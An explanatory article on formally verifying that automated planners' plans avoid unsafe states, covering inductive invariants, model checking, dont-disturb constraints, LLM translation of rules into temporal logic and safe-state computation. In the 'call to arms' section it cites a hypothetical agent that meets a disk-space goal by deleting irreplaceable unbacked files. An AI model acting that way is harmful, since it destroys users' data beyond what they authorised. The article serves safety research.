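# Verifying that a planner's plans are safe, and re-verifying them when the agent learns

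## What a plan-safety guarantee says

An automated planner is an artificial intelligence program that takes a description of a situation, a list of available actions and usually a goal, and works out in advance which actions to take. Planetary rovers and underwater vehicles use planners, and a bad plan can result in the loss of the vehicle. Formal verification, a discipline developed for computer hardware and software, can prove mathematically that a plan never leads to any outcome on a declared list of bad ones.

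Such a proof holds only for one plan, from certain starting situations, and under certain kinds of outside interference. A reader has to know these conditions exactly to judge what the proof is worth.

### States, actions and disturbances

A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, in the terms the planner uses. In *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, Chrpa and Karpas (2024) represent a state as a set of variables with one value each. In their underwater vehicle example, the variables record where the vehicle is, which cells of the sea are free, and whether the vehicle is still intact. An action has a precondition, which must hold before the agent can take the action, and effects, which are the values the action sets. For example, moving to a neighbouring cell has the precondition that the cell is free and the effect that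 the vehicle is now in that cell.

A disturbance is a change of state that the agent does not control. The planning literature calls it an exogenous event. Chrpa and Karpas build events from the same two parts as actions, and the only difference is that the agent does not control events. For example, a ship can move along its lane into the next cell, destroying the vehicle if it is in that cell. Their later paper, *Complete and Optimal Robust Planning Against Nature* (2026), calls the source of such events "nature" because it need not have a goal of its own.

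The states, actions and disturbances make up the domain model. A proof of safety is about this model, and it applies to the real sea only as far as the model is accurate.

A plan is the planner's output, and it can take several forms. It may be a fixed sequence of actions, which people can read easily and the vehicle can carry out without sensing its surroundings. It may be a finite-state automaton, a diagram of modes with rules for switching between them. Or it may be a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Many current policies are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews the methods for checking these policies.

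A run is a sequence of states that can result when the agent follows its plan from some initial state, under any disturbances the model permits. There are usually many possible runs. The start set is the set of initial states the guarantee is meant to cover, and the reachable set contains every state that occurs in any run from the start set.

### The guarantee as a formula

Write S₀ for the start set, U for the set of unsafe states, π for the policy, and dₜ for the disturbance at turn t. Each turn leads to a next state that depends on the current state, the action and the disturbance:

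sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(sₜ), dₜ)

The guarantee is then

for all s₀ ∈ S₀, for all permitted d₀, d₁, d₂, …, for all t ≥ 0: sₜ ∉ U.

In words, no run from the start set ever reaches an unsafe state, so the reachable set and U share no states. Marzari and colleagues give the same formula for a world without disturbances, where the middle "for all" drops out. The formula also covers a plan that is a fixed sequence or an automaton, provided the state includes the plan's current step or mode.

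Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, fold the disturbances into the actions. For them T(s, a) is the set of all states that may follow action a in state s. They then give every state a value:

V(s) = 1 if s is itself unsafe (a "fail state"); otherwise V(s) = the maximum of V(s′) over all s′ in T(s, π(s)).

The policy is safe from s exactly when V(s) = 0. V(s) is a worst-case measure because it takes the maximum over outcomes, so a single bad outcome makes it 1, however unlikely that outcome is. Other methods in the survey by Marzari and colleagues use likelihoods to bound the chance of failure.

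A state is safe if some policy avoids every fail state from there, whatever disturbances occur. The agent's own policy may still be unsafe from that state. Schmalz and Jain call a safe state paired with the policy's action there a "fault" if that action can lead to an unsafe state. Finding faults is useful because they show where the policy can be repaired.

The formula also doesn't require success. For example, a vehicle that stays in a dock no ship can enter satisfies it without collecting any samples.

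### Inductive invariants

Nobody can check the formula by listing runs, because t has no upper limit and the number of disturbance sequences grows with every turn. The usual way round this is to find a set of states J with three properties:

1. J contains the start set: S₀ ⊆ J.
2. J contains no unsafe state: J ∩ U = ∅.
3. The agent never leaves J: if s ∈ J, then F(s, π(s), d) ∈ J for every permitted disturbance d.

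A set with these properties is an inductive invariant. *Forward Invariant Cuts to Simplify Proofs of Safety* (2015) calls it a safety certificate and names the three properties initialized, safe and invariant.

The proof is by induction. By property 1, every run begins in J. By property 3, if the state at turn t is in J, so is the state at turn t + 1. Every state of every run is therefore in J, and by property 2 none of them is unsafe. The proof holds for runs of any length and for any sequence of permitted disturbances, even one chosen by an adversary with full knowledge of the policy, because property 3 covers every permitted disturbance at every state.

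Each property can fail separately. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which an invariant did not cover the whole start set. For an oscillator with two state variables, x and y, the method found a simple policy and an invariant for it, but the initial state x = 2.249, y = 2 lay outside the invariant, so the proof did not cover runs starting there. The method then constructed a second policy with its own invariant and combined the two policies into one program. The program applies a policy whose invariant contains the current state, and aborts if neither invariant does. Together the invariants cover the whole start set, which neither does alone.

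### A robot in a gusty corridor

As an example, a robot moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 8 and a drop at cell 9. It may start in any cell from 0 to 8. Each turn, the robot acts, and then a gust pushes it 0 or 1 cells towards the drop. Its policy is to advance one cell towards the drop when it is in cells 0 to 6, and to retreat one cell when it is in cell 7 or 8.

The candidate for J is the set of cells 0 to 8. This is the start set, so J contains the start set, and it does not contain cell 9. Only property 3 remains to be checked.

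| Cell before the turn | Action | Cell after the action | Cell after the gust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | advance | 1 to 7 | 1 to 8 |
| 7 | retreat | 6 | 6 or 7 |
| 8 | retreat | 7 | 7 or 8 |

Every entry in the last column lies between 1 and 8. The robot never leaves J, so it never falls, however long it runs. The proof consists of 18 small checks, two gusts for each of nine cells.

A poor choice of J shows neither that the policy is safe nor that it is unsafe. For example, cells 0 to 7 fail as a choice of J because a robot on cell 6 can advance to 7 and the gust can then push it to 8. This failure is due to the choice of J and doesn't make the policy any less safe.

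A safety condition often holds on every run without being inductive. For example, a robot might start on any of cells 0 to 7, advance from cells 0 to 5 and retreat from 6 and 7, but have a faulty rule that makes it advance from cell 8. It never falls, because it never reaches cell 8. But the set "anywhere except cell 9" includes cell 8, from which the faulty rule would send the robot over the edge, so property 3 fails. The solution is to add the condition that the robot is never on cell 8, and to prove the two conditions together. *Interactive Safety Verification of Distributed Protocols by Inductive Proof Decomposition* (2024) says that inductive invariants typically take this form, with the safety condition strengthened by several smaller lemmas. Finding the lemmas is most of the work in such proofs.

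### Two things called perturbation

The gust is a disturbance from outside, and the domain model lists its possible sizes. By contrast, if the robot learns a new rule, say to advance from cell 7 as well, the plan changes while the corridor and the gusts stay the same.

The literature uses "perturbation" for both disturbances and plan changes. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000), perturbations are operators, such as mutations, that a learning algorithm applies to the agent's own plan. In the survey by Marzari and colleagues, they are noise or adversarial interference in the policy's input. Separate terms are useful because the two affect the proof differently. A disturbance included in the model needs no further checking, because property 3 already allows for it. A plan change replaces π in property 3, so the old checks no longer apply wherever the new π differs from the old one.

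In the corridor, only the checks for cell 7 need redoing, and one of them fails because the gust can blow the robot onto cell 9 after it advances from 7 to 8. Cell 7 is still a safe state, since the old policy kept the robot safe from there. The pair of cell 7 and "advance" is therefore a fault in Schmalz and Jain's sense.

### Model checking and its errors

Model checking automates this kind of work by determining whether a finite model of a system has a given property. Gordon describes it as essentially a brute-force search through all reachable states. If the property fails, the model checker outputs a counterexample, which is a run that violates the property.

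Under the original corridor policy, a robot that starts on cell 0 may be on cell 1 or 2 after one turn, so the first round of the search finds cells 0 to 2. The next three rounds extend this set to cells 0 to 4, 0 to 6 and 0 to 8. The fifth round adds nothing, so the search can stop. The final set does not contain cell 9, and it is the smallest inductive invariant for that start.

The search must end because there are finitely many states, but it may take very long. Gordon's running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet, whose plans have two, two and three modes, giving 12 joint states. She remarks that most readers could not tell from the diagrams whether the three plans together satisfy even two simple conditions. Each further agent multiplies the number of joint states, so the work of searching them grows exponentially with the number of agents. By the time she wrote, special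 reduction techniques had handled a system with 10¹²⁰ states, but many of them applied only to certain systems, and few ran without human help.

To reduce this computation, many verifiers approximate. A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe plan safe, and complete if it never rejects a safe plan. Suppose a verifier for the corridor keeps only two facts, that the robot is somewhere on cells 0 to 8 and that it moves one cell forward or back. Because it doesn't track which move the robot makes from which cell, it must allow for an advance from cell 8, so it rejects the original policy. This verifier is sound because it considers every real run, along with some impossible ones, but it is not complete because the policy it rejects is safe.

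A method can fail to find a safe plan even when one exists. In their 2026 paper, Chrpa and Karpas describe a ship with too little fuel to reach the bottom row of the grid, so a vehicle can safely cross the ship's lane there. Their earlier method ignores fuel consumption, so it treats the ship as able to sail on and finds no safe plan. This error doesn't endanger the vehicle, but a result of "no solution" may mean either that no safe plan exists or that the method missed one. The method's advantage is speed. The approximate check in their 2024 paper runs in polynomial time, while the exact problem is PSPACE-complete and has no known polynomial-time method.

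For a safety guarantee soundness is the property one cannot give up. An incomplete verifier wastes good plans; an unsound one certifies bad ones.

*A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms* (Tsukada, Unno and colleagues, 2025) shows that several well-known verification algorithms share one structure, in which the search for a proof and the search for a counterexample guide each other. If a system is safe but the verifier's language can't express any invariant that proves it, the search can go on forever.

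### Why testing is not enough

A test checks one or more runs for failures. A failing run proves the plan unsafe, just as a model checker's counterexample does, but passing tests don't rule out failures in the untested runs. Over 20 turns, the corridor has 2²⁰ gust patterns for each of nine starting cells, which makes more than nine million runs, and a robot that works for a day takes far more than 20 turns.

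Testing only the extreme cases can still miss an unsafe policy. Under the changed policy, which advances from cell 7, a robot that starts on cell 0 stays safe if there is a gust every turn or no gust at all. With a gust every turn, it goes to 2, 4, 6 and 8, then stays on 8 because the gust returns it each time it retreats to 7. With no gusts, it walks to cell 8 and then moves back and forth between 7 and 8. A tester who tried only these two cases would approve the policy, however long the tests ran. But if the first turn is calm and the rest are gusty, the robot goes to 1, 3, 5, 7 and over the edge.

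Checking decisions one at a time is also not enough. Marzari and colleagues distinguish "step-wise" verification, which checks whether a policy can choose a forbidden action for any input in a given region, from "multi-step" verification, which follows the policy and its surroundings over time. "Never advance from cell 8" is a sensible step-wise condition. The changed policy satisfies it, but the robot still falls because it advances from cell 7 and is then hit by a gust. Step-wise tools are more mature, and in the survey's comparison of formal tools, only one, based on a method from control theory, covers whole runs. A correct certificate from one of the others may not establish the guarantee in the formula above.

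*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) includes, as one of its baselines, a neural network that acts as a safety filter on a vehicle's movements. Such filters typically have their safety conditions enforced only at sampled states, and this one frequently failed to keep the vehicle safe. The paper's own method, which uses formal reachability analysis, did keep it safe. This comparison doesn't measure how often such filters fail, because it covers a single baseline chosen by the people who proposed the alternative, but it does show that the gap between sampled states and all states can matter in use. The paper also shows a weakness of formal methods. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 units, the computed outer bound on the reachable set grew without limit while the actual trajectories stayed bounded, so the bound could not certify that the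 planner was safe.

### From a call to arms to a cycle

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, presented the problem to the planning community as "a call to arms". One of their examples is a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent, which it does by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They wanted a credible and computationally tractable way to prevent this, since a planner that has to prove a deep theorem before every action is of little use. They proposed constraints that a planner can check with little computation as it builds a plan, under the standard assumptions of the time: the agent knows the initial state completely, nothing except the agent changes the world, and every action has one predictable result. In the formula, S₀ then has a single member and there are no disturbances, so a plan has exactly one run. The paper ends by asking how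 to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

Gordon, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, took up their appeal for agents that learn and proposed a cycle of verification and repair. Engineers or an evolutionary algorithm first produce a plan in the form of an automaton. A model checker verifies the plan before the agents go into the field, and someone repairs it if it fails. In the field, the agents change their plans when circumstances require it. For example, a lander with a damaged transmitter may drop the action of transmitting. After a change, one agent verifies the plan again. If a condition no longer holds, the counterexample guides the choice of a different change or a repair. The cycle continues for as long as the agents operate. The first verification can be slow, but re-verification happens during the mission, perhaps with only minutes available. Gordon's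 paper is mostly about making re-verification fast or showing that some plan changes don't require it.

The work follows the order of the cycle. Before a plan can be verified, someone has to write down the safety conditions and choose a start set that the guarantee can cover. The next step is to prove that the plan is safe, whether it is a fixed sequence of actions or a policy. When the agent learns, someone has to determine which plan changes leave the proof valid, and redo as little of the proof as possible for the others.

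Gordon's cycle re-verifies the plan when it changes, but a safety guarantee can also fail while the plan stays the same. If a two-cell gust blows down the corridor, the robot on cell 6 falls, even though every step of the proof was correct. Marzari and colleagues still list this as an open problem in 2026, because most methods assume that the dynamics are known or closely approximated, while real systems face disturbances and changing conditions. The domain model therefore has to be made good enough to trust first, and the proof then has to be renewed when a disturbance occurs that the model doesn't include.

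## Writing down the conditions a plan must respect

The guarantee in the previous section takes the set U of unsafe states as given. In practice someone has to write it down, usually starting from something much vaguer, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law: a robot must not hurt a human, or let one come to harm by failing to act. No program can test a plan against "harm". Gordon points out that engineers first have to turn such a law into specific properties, such as "Never delete a user's file."

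Weld and Etzioni considered several ways to write down the conditions a plan must respect. A utility function, which ranks states of the world from better to worse, can express more than a list of prohibitions. But the planner then has to find the best plan rather than any plan that works, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. They also considered a general temporal logic but rejected it as intractable. They settled for two narrow constraints, dont-disturb and restore.

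### Dont-disturb and restore

Dont-disturb takes a condition C and requires that none of the agent's actions make C false. For a software agent that manages files, one such constraint is

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)).

The condition requires every file f to still exist or have a backup on tape, so the agent may delete only files with a backup.

Write W₀ for the initial state, Wⱼ for the state after the j-th action, and Cθ for the condition C with particular names in place of its variables. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if

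for every j from 1 to n and every θ: if Cθ holds in W₀, then Cθ holds in Wⱼ.

Because of the "if", the agent need not correct violations that exist when it starts. For example, if the condition requires all of a certain user's files to be read-protected, and one is already readable, the agent can leave that file alone. The set of unsafe states therefore depends on the initial state. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a fixed set, defined by an "avoid condition" that must be false throughout the plan, whatever the initial state.

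The "if" also means that dont-disturb constraints never conflict with one another, because a plan with no actions changes nothing and so satisfies any set of them. No algorithm can always decide whether a set of constraints is consistent when the constraints require conditions to hold outright. The drawback of the "if" is that the constraint doesn't protect a file that a user saves after the agent has started, because that file doesn't satisfy C in W₀. Weld and Etzioni rule this case out by assuming that only the agent changes the world, but it would be common on a shared computer.

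Restore is weaker because it concerns only the final state. Under restore(compressed(f)), an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them, provided it compresses them again before it finishes. A plan satisfies restore(C) with respect to a goal G if

for every θ: if Cθ holds in W₀, then Cθ holds in Wₙ or G implies ¬Cθ.

The last clause gives the goal priority, so a user who asks for an uncompressed file gets one. Dont-disturb has no such clause, so if the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files that have no backup, it must refuse the order. The two differ because dont-disturb is for results so hazardous that the agent should never cause them, whoever asks. Untidiness is a nuisance, and Weld and Etzioni assume that a direct order overrides a user's general wish for tidiness.

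### How the planner removes a threat

The planner builds a plan by adding actions one at a time. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would make the constraint false. For example, an effect that makes P false violates the constraint P ∨ Q only if Q is false too, so the condition is ¬Q. If the condition is "false", there is no conflict and the planner adds the action.

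Suppose the agent has to reduce disk use and considers the command rm paper.tex, which deletes a file. The effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file, and the computed condition is that paper.tex is not on tape. The planner then has four options:

1. **Disavow.** If the effect is already true in the initial state, the planner can add the action. This fails here because paper.tex exists.
2. **Confront.** If the effect occurs only when some condition S holds, the planner can add the action together with a new subgoal, that S be false when the agent takes it. This fails too, because rm deletes unconditionally. It would work for a clean-up command that deletes only files marked as temporary, since the agent could first remove the mark from paper.tex.
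3. **Evade.** The planner accepts the effect but ensures that the violation condition is false afterwards. It reasons backwards through the action to find what must hold beforehand. Since rm doesn't alter the tape, paper.tex must already be on tape, so the planner adds a step that archives it.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The agent therefore either archives the paper before deleting it or frees the space in some other way.

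The planner detects harm in polynomial time, in the sense that comparing an action with a constraint takes time proportional to e × c, where e is the number of elementary facts in the action's effects and c is the number in the constraint. The whole search for a plan has no such bound. Constraints may speed it up by ruling out options, but they may also force the planner to search much deeper, or even forever. The test for harm is sound but not complete. When an action still contains an unfilled variable, as in "delete some file x", the computed condition can be too broad, and the planner may reject a safe plan. Weld and Etzioni believed that correcting this would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

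The planner handles restore constraints in a second phase. Once it has a safe plan, it applies the same test to find what the plan leaves untidy, adds a clean-up goal for each item, and abandons any goal it can't achieve. It must also test the clean-up actions, because wiping a worktop may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The result can still be untidy, because the second phase doesn't reconsider an irreversible action chosen in the first phase, even if a tidy alternative existed. Weld and Etzioni never met this problem in the cases they tried, but their evidence is informal and, as they explain, most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

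All of this assumes a known initial state, a static world and predictable actions. The test also requires a complete model, in which each action's description lists every fact the action changes. For example, the description of lifting block A off block B must include both that A is no longer on B and that B is now clear. If a description omits an effect, the planner can't detect any harm that effect causes. The omission is an error in the domain model, not in the constraints.

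### "Never" and "eventually"

Dont-disturb is a kind of "never" condition. Gordon distinguishes invariance properties, which require that something never happens, from response properties, which require that every trigger is eventually followed by a response. In her example of two rovers and a lander, the far rover passes samples to the intermediary rover, which delivers them to the lander. One invariance property is that the intermediary rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting:

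□¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

A response property is that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives:

□(F-deliver → ◇L-receive)

The symbols come from linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on runs. □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

A finite run can refute an invariance property, because the property fails at a definite moment, but only an infinite run can refute a response property, because after any finite run the response might still come. In a finite model, such an infinite run amounts to a loop that the agents can repeat forever after the trigger without giving the response. Verifiers use automata to look for these loops. An inductive invariant is not enough to prove a response property, since an agent can satisfy the invariant forever and never respond.

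Gordon's two properties are conditions on actions, whereas the set U contains states. In the corridor, "the robot is never on cell 9" is a condition on states, while the step-wise rule "never advance from cell 8", which did not prevent a fall, is a condition on actions. Conditions on actions are still useful where people object to an act regardless of its consequences. A verifier can treat them as conditions on states if each state records the last action.

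Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, extended ethical principles from single actions to whole plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) defines a plan as permissible under "deontology" if it contains no inherently bad action, and under "do no harm" if it has caused none of the bad facts that hold in the final state. A plan that damages something and then repairs it satisfies "do no harm", but it would violate a dont-disturb constraint, which applies after every action.

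### Where a specification fails

A plan can provably meet its conditions and still cause a harm nobody listed. Weld and Etzioni imagine a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. That plan would pass verification if the conditions covered only the pothole.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tried to do without a list of harms. They count any change not specified in the goal as a side effect, and look for the plan with the fewest. In one of their test problems, a robot truck leaks oil on every cell it touches on the way to a factory. Animals can't enter oily cells, and the truck can clean only three. An ordinary planner's route caused 17 side effects and cut the animals off from all three of their possible goals. Minimising side effects reduced the count to 13,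 but still left all three goals out of reach. Planning to keep those goals reachable instead blocked only one. This took 38 seconds of planning instead of half a second, and someone had to list the animals' goals, which is much like listing harms.

The method also needs a model that can represent the harm. A planner can't avoid breaking a vase if no variable records whether the vase is broken. Having the variable may not be enough, though. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of an agent that observes the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds.

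A specification can also hold only because the agent does nothing, like the vehicle that stays in its dock. Response properties have the same weakness, because they hold when their trigger never occurs. A far rover that collects samples forever and never delivers them satisfies "whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives". The remedy is to verify separately that the trigger occurs, or that the plan reaches its goal. Gordon makes the related point that blocking a forbidden action while the agent is running prevents the action but doesn't ensure that the rest of the plan is still good.

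Doing nothing can be harmful, and the second half of Asimov's law covers this. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a test case in which a human walks towards a dangerous place and a robot can intercept them. A robot that stands still violates no dont-disturb constraint, because the constraint covers only what the robot's own actions change. Weld and Etzioni suggested adding an argument that names whose actions a constraint covers: the agent's own, a particular person's, or everyone's. They warned that the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might tidy up while someone is still working, and that it might neglect useful work to watch constantly for danger.

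The guarantee in the previous section can cover inaction if the domain model includes the human's steps as disturbances and U contains every state in which the human has reached the dangerous place. A policy of standing still then fails verification, but so does every other policy if the start set includes a state in which the human is too close to the danger for the robot to reach them in time.

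### Rules in ordinary language

Most people write rules in English, and someone or something has to translate them into logic. The translation may have several defensible answers. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGuard*, take the rule "every request is followed by a grant". The grant could come in the same step, in the next step, or at any later step. With ○ for "in the next step", these readings are:

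- □(request → grant)
- □(request → ○grant)
- □(request → ○◇grant)

Which one is correct depends on what the writer meant, so there is no authoritative answer against which to check a translation.

Large language models now write some of these conditions. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, with five attempts at each, and judged the 450 resulting formulas by hand. About a quarter were wrong. The most accurate model, GPT 5.2, was right in 83 per cent of its attempts. Developers have since released stronger models, so the error rates may have fallen.

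The most dangerous errors are formulas that can be true when the rule is broken, and Newcomb and Ochoa counted 23 of these. One requirement permitted manual override of a control except under two special conditions, e and h. Only 17 per cent of attempts at it succeeded. A typical wrong formula had this form, where a means that automatic control is active and p that override is permitted:

□((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → ○p)

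If e holds, the "if" part is false, so the implication counts as true. The formula therefore requires that override be permitted in normal conditions but never forbids it under e or h. A sound verifier using this formula would certify a plan that breaks the rule. The prohibition needs the reverse implication, □(p → (¬e ∧ ¬h)).

Automatic checks don't catch this kind of error. Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, built a translator that tests whether each formula is trivial, meaning that every run satisfies it or none does. On held-out data, 86 per cent of its formulas passed this test, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference translation. At least 58 per cent therefore passed but differed from the reference, though some of these may be reasonable alternative readings. Andresel and colleagues check whether formulas conflict with one another, which finds contradictory rules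 but misses a wrong formula that is consistent with the rest. The override formula is not trivial, so it would pass both checks if no other rule conflicted with it.

*NeuroSTAR* (2026) makes the more general criticism that when a single model produces the translation, nothing outside the model checks for the blind spots it acquired in training. Asking the person who wrote the rule is one outside check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that translation into temporal logic was 86 per cent accurate when a user helped to resolve ambiguities, and 44 per cent accurate without this help. For translation into PDDL, the standard input language for planners, the survey reports that more than 96 per cent of translations were grammatical, but only 25 to 34 per cent had the right meaning.

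Ambiguity about time is a particular difficulty. In "reach the dock and avoid the shipping lane for ten minutes", the time limit may apply to one instruction or both. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports a small test of ChatGPT, using one prompt and five ambiguous sentences. Of the 14 formulas ChatGPT produced, 11 matched a legitimate reading, and its main error was to attach the condition to the wrong period.

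Newcomb and Ochoa recommend that a person inspect especially carefully every formula that contains an implication. One simple check is to write down a run that clearly breaks the rule and confirm that the formula is false for that run. This check would have exposed the override error.

### Scoring plans with a classifier

*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to judge plans against rules written in English, so that each new rule doesn't have to be translated. One language model writes a plan as a short program of robot commands. A second language model, the "interpreter", takes the plan and a rule and outputs a verdict on whether the plan complies, with an explanation. A small neural network then converts the plan and the explanation into a point in a ten-dimensional space.

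RepV trained this network on 400 plans and 15 rules, each rule with a formula in temporal logic. A model checker determined whether each plan complied with the rule it was paired with. The network learned to separate cases where the interpreter's answer was right from those where it was wrong. For a new plan, RepV keeps the interpreter's answer if the network places the case on the "right" side, and reverses it otherwise.

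Yang and colleagues call a plan "safe" when the interpreter and the model checker give the same verdict on it, so a plan that drives into a pedestrian is "safe" if the interpreter correctly classifies it as breaking the rule.

RepV also estimates the probability that its answer is correct. It measures the distance d from the new point to the centre of the nearer cluster, and uses 400 further samples to estimate

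Pr[a sample belongs to that cluster | its distance from the centre is at most d].

In one example, the interpreter wrongly reported that a plan for crossing an intersection broke the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV reversed this result with an estimated probability of 97.1 per cent, and the model checker confirmed that the plan complied.

RepV was at least 95 per cent accurate in simulated driving and on a wheeled outdoor robot, and at least 90 per cent accurate on a legged indoor robot and a drone. Each of these tests had 40 plans and five rules. RepV did better than both a language model alone and an ordinary neural classifier.

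If a plan must satisfy five rules, each judgement is 95 per cent accurate and the errors are independent, all five judgements are correct only about 77 per cent of the time. A proof covers every permitted run of one plan, while RepV's score is an average over many plans. The estimate above averages over all samples closer to the centre than the new one, so it can be too favourable for a plan at the edge of a cluster.

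The score also relies on new plans coming from the same distribution as the 400 calibration samples. Yang and colleagues used the scores to retrain the planner, which raised the share of compliant plans by 10 to 20 per cent. But a retrained planner produces a different distribution of plans, and choosing plans for their high scores can also favour plans the classifier overrates.

Any mistake in the formulas used to label the training data carries over to the classifier. The paper gives "Yield to pedestrian" as □pedestrian → ○¬publish-velocity. By the usual convention, □ applies only to "pedestrian", so the robot would have to stop only if a pedestrian were present at every moment, forever. The intended formula is presumably □(pedestrian → ○¬publish-velocity), and the missing brackets may be only a typo. But if the model checker had used the formula as printed, it would have labelled dangerous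 plans as compliant, and the classifier would have been trained on those wrong labels.

When a rule has a correct formula, RepV's score offers little advantage over model checking, which took less than 0.1 seconds per plan compared with an average of 2.5 seconds for RepV. RepV is more useful for rules that nobody has formalised, but its accuracy on them is unknown because establishing the right answer in the tests required a formula for every rule.

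## Choosing the initial states the guarantee can cover

After the safety conditions are written down, the next step is to choose the start set S₀, the initial states the guarantee will cover. No plan can be safe from every initial state, because some states are already unsafe and from others harm can follow whatever the agent does. For example, no policy can stop a fast car one metre from a wall from crashing. If S₀ contains even one such state, every plan fails verification. It therefore helps to first identify the states from which some policy could avoid harm.

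### A game against the disturbances

These are the safe states, and they are the solution to a game. The agent chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent, who represents the worst case, chooses one of the permitted disturbances. The opponent wins if play reaches an unsafe state, and the agent wins if play goes on forever without reaching one. A state is safe exactly when the agent has a winning strategy from it.

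The solution comes from working backwards. As before, let T(s, a) be the set of states that may follow action a in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states. Call a state "lost" if the opponent can win from it. The set of lost states grows in rounds:

L₀ = U

Lᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢ together with every state s such that, for every action a, T(s, a) contains a member of Lᵢ.

The computation stops at the first round that adds no states, which must happen eventually if there are finitely many. The final set is called the opponent's attractor to U. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* (2019), a paper on games played forever on a graph, defines an attractor as the set of positions from which a player can ensure a visit to the target in any number of steps.

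From a state that joins in round i, the opponent can force play into U within i turns. At each turn, whatever the agent does, some disturbance leads to a state from an earlier round. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) gives the attacking player the same kind of strategy, which is to always move to a position of lower rank.

A state that never joins has at least one action whose outcomes all lie outside the final set. A policy that always takes such an action never enters the set. The states outside the set therefore form an inductive invariant for that policy, and they are the largest start set that any guarantee can cover. The policy can depend on the current state alone, without the history of the run.

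Schmalz and Jain write the backward step as an update to a value V(s), which is 1 for states known to be lost and 0 for the others:

V(s) ← the minimum over actions a of the maximum over s′ in T(s, a) of V(s′).

The value now includes a minimum because the agent can choose its action. For a fixed policy, the value used only the maximum, since the policy determined the action.

### The corridor in a stronger wind

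Suppose gusts in the corridor can push the robot up to two cells towards the drop, while the robot can still retreat only one cell per turn. There is a wall behind cell 0, so a robot that retreats from cell 0 stays there. Retreating is always the best choice because advancing brings the robot closer to the drop.

| Round | Cell lost | Cell after retreating | Cell after a two-cell gust |
|---|---|---|---|
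| 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 (the drop) |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2 |

After eight rounds, cells 0 to 8 are all lost, so no plan can pass verification from any starting cell. Under the original one-cell gusts, the first round adds no lost cells, so all nine cells are safe.

This is a worst-case result. A robot that starts on cell 0 and keeps retreating falls only after eight two-cell gusts, so it may last a long time if such gusts are rare. But no policy can guarantee safety here. The only options are to change the robot or its surroundings, or to accept a weaker guarantee. If the robot could retreat two cells per turn, for example, all nine cells would be safe again.

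A smaller change makes some of the cells safe. Suppose there is a kerb at the far edge of cell 4 that the robot can drive over but a gust can't push it across. Cells 8, 7 and 6 are lost in the first three rounds as before. The computation stops in the fourth round because a robot on cell 5 can retreat to cell 4, where the kerb holds it. A guarantee can cover cells 0 to 5, and whoever deploys the robot must make sure it starts on one of them.

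The result also depends on disturbances and actions alternating. Two one-cell gusts between consecutive actions can push the agent as far as one two-cell gust, so a corridor that is safe with one gust per turn cannot be made safe with two.

### Computing safe states in large models

The backward computation takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but a model described by variables can have an enormous number of states. Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms that deal with this differently. In the table, n is the number of states, m is the number of actions (counted separately in each state), and b is the largest number of outcomes any action has. The best cases assume that a safe policy exists.

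| Algorithm | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | proportional to the number of fail states | proportional to b × m |
| TarjanSafe | proportional to the number of states the smallest safe policy can reach | exponential |
| iPI | the same as TarjanSafe | at most proportional to b × m × n |

Prop-U does the backward computation by keeping a list of lost states, which at first contains only the fail states. It takes a state from the list and crosses off every action that can lead there. When a state has no actions left, Prop-U adds it to the list. Since b × m is roughly the number of transitions, the worst case is linear, and Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm can do better.

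Prop-U nevertheless failed on their benchmarks, which have up to 80 integer variables bounded by 70. This allows more than 10¹⁴⁰ combinations of values, and the program ran out of memory while listing the unsafe ones, called fail states, before taking any backward steps. A second version used binary decision diagrams, which can represent huge sets of states in compressed form. It could represent the fail states, but the diagrams became too large for memory after a few backward steps.

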